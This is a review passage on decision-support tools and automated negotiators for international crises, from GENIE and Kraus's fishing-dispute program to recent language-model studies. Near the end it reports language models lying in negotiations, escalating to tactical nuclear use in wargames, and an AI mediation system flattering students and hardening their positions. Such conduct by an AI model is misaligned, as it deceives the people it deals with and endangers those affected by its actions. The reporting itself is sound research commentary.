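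In the autumn of 1996 the experimenters varied the mix of people in each group. Groups whose members had similar levels of complexity mostly reached agreement, while groups with very different levels mostly ended in violence. Santmire, Kraus and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Cognitive Diversity on Crisis Negotiations*, also found that similar groups did better. Their participants all used a decision support system, so the experiments compare kinds of groups and don't measure what the software contributed. Wilkenfeld and Kraus acknowledge that governments cannot choose adversaries who think as they do, but suggest that knowing about the difference could help a negotiator plan.

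Wilkenfeld later studied mediators directly. He worked with Kraus on a conference paper, *Cognitive complexity and the mediation of international disputes* (2000), but she did not co-write *Mediating International Crises* (2003). In that study, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues found that simulated crises with a mediator were shorter, ended in agreement more often and left the parties more satisfied. Mediators who manipulated the parties, which a Routledge book description defines as using sanctions or rewards, did better than those who only helped them communicate. The advantage may depend on how success is measured. In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006), Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues found that in real crises between 1918 and 2001, manipulation did most to produce formal agreements, while helping the parties communicate did most to reduce tension afterwards.

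### Objections to the scores

GENIE scores outcomes using multi-attribute utility analysis. American teams had used this method to prepare for real talks about the Panama Canal, military bases in the Philippines and oil tanker safety (Spector 1993, *Supporting Negotiations*). For the tanker talks, the team played the parts of 21 other countries to estimate what each wanted. Spector favours the method but sets out several criticisms of it. Wilkenfeld and colleagues state these criticisms in their own way and reply to them.

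The first problem is that objectives overlap. Adding points makes sense only if each objective is separate. If a failed raid damages India's image abroad and its relations with the United States, and these are partly the same thing, the model counts some of the damage twice. Wilkenfeld and colleagues reply that they don't claim the method is perfect, and that people are unlikely to do better when weighing many connected criteria in their heads.

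They similarly answer the objection that it is hard to judge the preferences of people from another culture by saying that a human negotiator has the same difficulty. This is fair, but negotiators usually know when they are guessing, and a guess displayed as a bar marked 567 looks like a measurement.

They also consider the complaint that the method treats preferences as static, although they change during talks. A hijacking is short, they say, so preferences are unlikely to change much, and the user can always alter the state of the world. But a short crisis can still be violent. If the hijackers killed a passenger, India might lose all interest in a deal it had wanted an hour before, and GENIE's user has no way to enter that change. Spector's own third criticism was slightly different. He objected that the method simply adds things up, while decision makers often revise one judgement in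 the light of another.

Spector answers the critics by saying that nobody should treat the numbers as exact, and that an analyst need only give the negotiator a ranking of the options. Spector adds that the main benefit often comes from building the model, because it makes people think the problem through. Neither defence helps GENIE much. India cannot use a ranking to decide whether a raid with a 60 per cent chance of success is better than a certain deal, because that depends on how much better success is than the deal, and how much worse failure is. And GENIE's users received the model complete, with points that the designers had chosen, so they did not get the benefit of building it.

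### Is it irrational to act on principle?

Wilkenfeld and colleagues think the players without GENIE were too overwhelmed to work out the scores under pressure, so they "irrationally" fell back on deeply held principles, even though this could cost them money. The quiz gives this explanation some support, because the same students could do the calculations when they had time.

A simpler explanation is that GENIE users thought about scores more because they spent two hours of training and then the whole simulation looking at them. The players also ranked their motives afterwards, when someone whose talks had ended in a raid might prefer to say they had acted on principle. A control group given a printed table of already calculated scores would have helped to separate these explanations. If those players had also ranked principle first, the difficulty of the arithmetic could not have been the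 reason.

Whether acting on principle was a mistake depends on what the students were trying to do. It probably was a mistake for a student who wanted the money. But the experimenters had also asked them to play governments and hijackers, and a student who believed that Pakistan should never reward a hijacking may have been playing the part well. The designers could answer that the points already account for the reasons behind such a principle, including the damage to a government's image. That is a good answer if they gave those reasons the right number of points. If they gave too few, a player who stuck to the principle may have served the country's interests better than one who followed the scores.

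Gerhard Hafner, writing as a practitioner in the volume that Spector edited, describes a real case of this kind. At the United Nations conference on the law of the sea, developing countries claimed wide continental shelves as part of their national wealth. The American delegate argued that most of them would find nothing there and would gain more from narrow national shelves and a large area open to all. The developing countries won the wide shelves anyway, and only a few states, mostly industrialized, benefited. Hafner counts this as a poor outcome. It was poor in expected revenue, but a government that cared about control of its own seabed would have scored it differently.

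### From students to diplomats

The subjects were all undergraduates, and professionals may gain less from GENIE. If some knowledge of international politics makes students much better at reaching agreement, as the finding about prior study suggests, professionals may already avoid many of the failures that GENIE was meant to prevent.

Diplomats also have staff, whereas in the experiment one student did the analysis, wrote the messages and made the decisions. A program that keeps that student from being overwhelmed may be much less helpful to a ministry with many analysts, although Spector points out that many delegations arrive at complicated talks having done very little analysis. He expected analytical tools to help negotiators' support staff first, and both he and Hafner thought the tools most useful before talks begin, when a government is still working out what it wants.

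The scratch pad might even do harm. In their chapter for Sisk, Daniel Druckman and Victor Robinson review research in which negotiators with attractive alternatives to a deal focused on their own interests and overestimated their opponents' alternatives, which led to worse agreements. A screen that keeps displaying the value of opting out could encourage the same behavior.

The students also had an advantage that no diplomat has, because the people who set the utility points also supplied GENIE's data. Its figures for what India and the hijackers wanted were therefore correct by definition. A foreign ministry would have to enter its own estimates, and some of them would be wrong. The 1995 experiment tested whether quick access to the right scores helps a negotiator, but not what happens when the scores are wrong. For example, if the program overstated how much the hijackers gain from another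 day of publicity, its user might offer them too much.

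## Experiments with an automated negotiator

Unlike GENIE, an automated negotiator has to decide for itself what to offer and when to give up. Kraus's Diplomat, a program that plays the game Diplomacy, was an early example. Kraus and Lehmann's *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* describes how it makes proposals to the other powers and judges the ones it receives. It also has to choose which of its plans to explain to a possible ally and which to hide. According to Kraus and Lehmann's *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), Diplomat consistently played better than people.

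In *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations*, Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues (2008) acknowledge that Diplomat played too few games for statistical tests and relied only on rules of thumb. Their own program starts from game theory. Hoz-Weiss, Kraus and colleagues (2002) introduced it in a two-page paper, *An Automated Negotiator for an International Crisis*, and the 2008 paper adds the full model and the results of 93 simulations with students.

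### The fishing dispute

This time the researchers used a real crisis. On 9 March 1995 a Canadian fisheries vessel, the Cape Roger, fired on and captured a Spanish trawler, the Estai, which Canada accused of catching turbot illegally. Spain sent a naval vessel to the Grand Banks to protect its other boats, and the two countries settled the dispute in April.

In the simulated version, a stock of flatfish straddles the edge of the waters where Canada controls fishing. Canada wants to preserve the stock, while Spain depends on fishing just outside the line. They negotiate over the season's total catch, from 1 to 54 tons, which they will divide equally. Canada can also subsidise the removal of up to 20 Spanish ships, and Spain can cut the pollution from its old boats by up to 50 per cent. Either country can impose trade sanctions on the other, or opt out by using military force, which may succeed,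 partly succeed or fail. If the talks are still going when the season opens, the status quo takes effect, which is worse for both than a reasonable deal.

The published utility points show how a deal's score adds up. Here the two sides agree in period 4 on a quota of 34 tons, with 10 ships subsidised, a 25 per cent pollution cut, and sanctions by Canada only:

| Term | Canada | Spain |
|---|---|---|
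| Reaching any agreement | 705 | 410 |
| Quota of 34 tons | -170 | +340 |
| 10 ships subsidised | +20 | +50 |
| Canadian sanctions on Spain | +10 | -30 |
| 25% pollution cut | +20 | -20 |
| Four periods of delay | -20 | +40 |
| **Total** | **565** | **790** |

Canada loses 5 points and Spain gains 10 for each ton, and again for each period of delay. Canada starts this crisis, but Spain gains from waiting, as the Initiator did in the 1993 theory.

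Military force is a poor choice for both Canada and Spain. At the start of the talks, a Canadian attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, a 30 per cent chance of partial success and a 60 per cent chance of failure, so its expected value to Canada is 0.1 × 860 + 0.3 × 510 + 0.6 × 310 = 425 points. By the same calculation, a Spanish attack is worth 295 points to Spain. The designers chose the points so that some agreement is always better for both sides than opting out, and both sides know all the points.

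### Working back from the deadline

The rules are looser than those of alternating offers. Either side can make an offer in any period, and if both do, the model picks one at random. Either side can also opt out in any period, which removes the 1993 model's penalty for making the first offer.

The program finds its offers by backward induction, starting with the last period. In that period, whoever makes the offer chooses the deal it likes best among those that both sides prefer to opting out and to the status quo. Suppose, with invented figures, that Canada would then propose 10 tons and Spain 46, with the other terms the same. Each has an even chance of getting its offer considered, so one period earlier they can expect an average of 28 tons if they wait. Spain would also gain 10 points by waiting, the value to it of one more ton, so it will not accept less than 29 tons now. Canada would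 lose 5 points by waiting, also the value to it of a ton, so it will concede up to 29 tons, and they settle on that amount. The same reasoning gives 30 tons for the period before that, and so on back to the start. The program stores one offer for each period.

If both players followed this plan, they would reach an agreement. But in preliminary experiments, people became frustrated with a program that followed it strictly, and the talks often ended without agreement. The program responded only to offers, because in the model no complaint or threat can change what either side should do. Silence followed by the same offer probably seemed stubborn to a student who had just made a threat.

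Kraus and colleagues therefore added several heuristics, one of which is to assume that people keep their promises. In the model, signing an agreement commits the parties only to the quota, so a strictly rational Spain would promise to halve its pollution and then do nothing, because the cut lowers its score by 25 points. Trusting such promises lets the revised program propose deals that include the cut. When the other side promises to do something during the talks, the program also sets a timer and sends a message if the time runs out before they do it.

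Other rules help the program haggle. Its owner can set its opening offer some way from the quota it is seeking, to leave room for bargaining, and decide how many points below its target it will accept. It can negotiate the whole package at once or one issue at a time. When it cannot accept a demand, it answers with stock phrases such as "Your demands have not been made in the spirit of fairness."

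The last rule deals with threats. Rational players would never opt out in this scenario, but people sometimes do. When the program receives a threat, or a comment that the talks are heading in a dangerous direction, it raises its estimate of the probability that the other side will opt out. If it predicts that the other side will opt out and it would do better by acting first, it does so. This makes sense for scoring points in a classroom, but it would be the most dangerous rule in the program in a real crisis, because people often make threats to get a better deal, and the program could start fighting in response to a bluff.

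### Results with students

The main experiment took place at Bar-Ilan University with computer science students, who could earn up to five extra points on their final grade. It consisted of 45 simulations of up to ten seven-minute periods: 15 between two people, 14 with the program playing Spain and 16 with the program playing Canada. The students had fifteen minutes to plan and a decision support system for looking up scores.

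| Mean result | Two people | Program as Spain | Program as Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's score, agreements only | 612 | 599 | 607 |
| Spain's score, agreements only | 723 | 845 | 827 |
| Joint score, agreements only | 1,336 | 1,445 | 1,434 |
| Joint score, all simulations | 1,246 | 1,397 | 1,286 |
| Quota agreed, in tons | 23.6 | 32.2 | 31.2 |
| Ships subsidised | 13.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Pollution cut | 30.8% | 50% | 45.8% |

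When the talks ended in agreement, the program playing Spain scored 122 points more than people playing Spain (p < 0.01). As Canada it did about as well as people, scoring 607 points to their 612. Averaged over both roles, the joint score in agreements was 1,440 with the program and 1,336 without it, which was also a significant difference.

Part of the joint gain came from ships. A subsidy for 20 ships is worth 45 points to Canada and 100 to Spain, so neither side has any reason to settle for fewer. People still agreed on only 13.5 on average, even with the scores on their screens, while the program never missed this gain. But about 40 of the 104 extra points came from the higher quota, because every additional ton takes 5 points from Canada and gives 10 to Spain. The designers' point values thus make more fishing a better joint result, even though the dispute is about overfishing. A government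 that cared more about the fish stock would judge the same deals differently.

Spain also received the whole joint gain, whether a person or the program played it. People who played Spain against the program averaged 827 points, compared with 723 against other people. Kraus and colleagues point out that the program could have done better as Canada, since people playing Spain would accept quotas of about 24 tons. It offered what a rational Spain would insist on, so students who would have accepted less received more.

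The averages for agreements leave out the simulations that ended with someone opting out. The paper does not give the number of these in each group, but it can be estimated from the printed averages. When the program played Canada, Canada averaged 607 points in agreements, 396 when someone opted out and 554 overall, which implies that about 4 of the 16 simulations ended in opting out. The same arithmetic gives 2 of the 15 simulations between people and 1 of the 14 in which the program played Spain. These estimates add up to seven, but the paper's text reports six.

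When failed negotiations are included, the joint gain with the program as Canada shrinks from 98 points to 40, and the program's own average falls to 554, below the 595 that people averaged in that role. With so few simulations, the difference in opting out could easily be chance, and Kraus and colleagues found no significant difference in Canada's scores. The program's advantage as Spain is better supported, since it averaged 808 points over all outcomes against 669 for people (p < 0.05). Still, the claim that the program raises the two sides' combined score rests on a test of the agreements alone, which leaves out the talks that ended in military force, the most important ones for a program meant to resolve crises.

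The researchers ran another 48 simulations at the University of Maryland as a check. The program always played Spain, and the countries were renamed Thule and Ultima so that the students' views of the real countries would not affect their play. When the two sides reached agreement, the program averaged 848 points, almost the same as at Bar-Ilan. The Maryland students averaged 568, significantly less than the 599 of the Bar-Ilan students in the same role, even though the Maryland students studied politics and had training in negotiation. Kraus and colleagues believe that the computer scientists mainly wanted points, while the politics students negotiated as they thought one should. If so, the Maryland result resembles the GENIE experiment, in which students without the program put principle first.

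Nobody at Maryland played against another person, so these runs cannot show whether the program did better than a Maryland student would have. They also provide little evidence of how often the talks failed, because the totals in the published table are identical to the Bar-Ilan figures.

The researchers noticed that students could rarely tell whether they were facing a person or the program, but they did not test this systematically. Human players, like the program, composed their messages from menus, which made the program much easier to mistake for a person.

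The program had complete information about the other side's preferences in all these simulations. Kraus and Wilkenfeld soon worked with Raz Lin and James Barry to address this limitation. Their 2006 paper on negotiating with incomplete information was a finalist for best paper at a European AI conference, according to Kraus's *Curriculum Vitae*.

### Language models as negotiators and advisers

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, have removed the need for menus because they can converse in ordinary language. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), such a model frames issues, makes concessions and appeals to fairness, much as people do, instead of calculating an equilibrium. This makes its behaviour harder to predict and analyse.

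A language model can also bargain well. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business school students negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 in free text at the end of a negotiation course. When they bargained over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60 per cent of the gains from the deal. In a job negotiation with several issues, for which the students had just had special coaching, the students took 54 per cent, a lead small enough to be due to chance. In a similar job negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87 per cent of the available joint gains, while two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent. People still miss some of the joint gains, as they did with the ship subsidies.

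Zhu and colleagues' negotiators used free language, but each side still had a private set of payoffs, which the researchers used to measure the results. Their experiment therefore tests bargaining for known goals, as the fishing dispute did. Game theory is still useful for judging such results. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which cites Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin's 1995 work as background, judges the deals that language models make against bargaining theory.

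Some newer automated negotiators accept offers too readily, the opposite of the stubborn equilibrium player's problem. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and programs that calculate the best move from probabilities. The calculating programs pushed hard and often rejected offers, while people made concessions for the sake of fairness. The language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Negotiators that behaved very differently could still achieve similar total gains, so a government could not tell from an average score how an automated negotiator would bargain.

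The 2008 program assumed that people would keep their word, but Zhu and colleagues found that language models often lied. GPT-5.2 lied at a rate of about 34 per cent, and models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a system that lets any language model play Diplomacy, the game Kraus began with, including its private talks. The system instructs the model to record the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out.

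Crisis simulations are more worrying. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The available actions included eight kinds of concession, from minimal to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them. GPT-5.2 was passive in the four games without a deadline and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it won six and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight.

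Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the change. The games also always produced a winner and a loser, whereas a deal in the fishing dispute could leave both sides better off. A model that refuses to concede when conceding means losing might behave differently when negotiating a catch quota. Still, the results suggest that a negotiator that seems restrained in open-ended talks may become less so as time runs out, and crises by definition leave little time. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier wargames in which five models were all prone to sudden escalation.

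So far, the public evidence shows diplomats using AI to help with their work, which is closer to GENIE's role than to the automated negotiator's. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* reports that the US State Department has trained about 55,000 people in generative AI and that staff across the department use StateChat, its internal general-purpose assistant. The Russian presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev has described a use much closer to bargaining. APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) quotes him as saying that one can have AI draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask how to make the text better reflect Russia's position.

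Dmitriev's method needs no table of utility points, which saves the work of building one. But its users can't see the score behind a comparison and ask where it came from, as GENIE users could. It is also unclear how much advice of this kind helps. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) randomly gave groups of negotiators an AI adviser, an AI coach, an AI delegate that could act for them, or nothing. Advice and coaching made almost no difference. Groups with delegates did somewhat better, but the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help.

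Kraus's recent work uses AI to support a human mediator. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a system of several language model components that prepares one party for mediation. One component talks with the person, another infers what he or she wants without anyone entering scores, a third checks each reply before the person sees it, and a fourth writes a report for the human mediator. In a trial with 38 students preparing for an invented quarrel between roommates, the system's estimates of their preferences had 36 per cent less error than those of professional mediators, and the students' trust rose about as much with the system as with the mediators.

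The system's messages were more flattering than those of the human mediators. About 37 per cent of them contained affirming content, compared with 19 per cent for the mediators. Students who talked to the system then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a person rated them as less important, which suggests that the system was hardening students' positions. The component that checked the system's messages had approved nearly all of them because no single friendly message was a problem. Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and test people's expectations, and in a second trial the share of affirming messages fell to 17 per cent. They did not follow the students into an actual negotiation, so nobody knows whether the preparation led to better deals. They write that they do not envision the system replacing human mediators.

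A language model can estimate what people want, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Kraus recalls a disagreement about this on the website of Michele Gelfand, with whom she built an earlier negotiating program. Gelfand thought the program should be cooperative, because people break agreements they consider unfair. Kraus thought it should maximise its expected utility, and that if unfairness leads to broken agreements, the utility function should account for that. Her answer is logically sound, but the designer still has to decide how many points fairness is worth, just as the designers of the fishing dispute had to decide how many points Canada loses for each ton of fish.

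The choice is harder still for governments. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that states pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at the same time, and deliberately misrepresent what they want. They call defining success "partly a political act". They screened 79,954 records of AI research and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy, even counting those that used a benchmark as a stand-in for real diplomatic work. They propose dividing diplomatic work into small tasks that researchers can test separately, with people combining the results.
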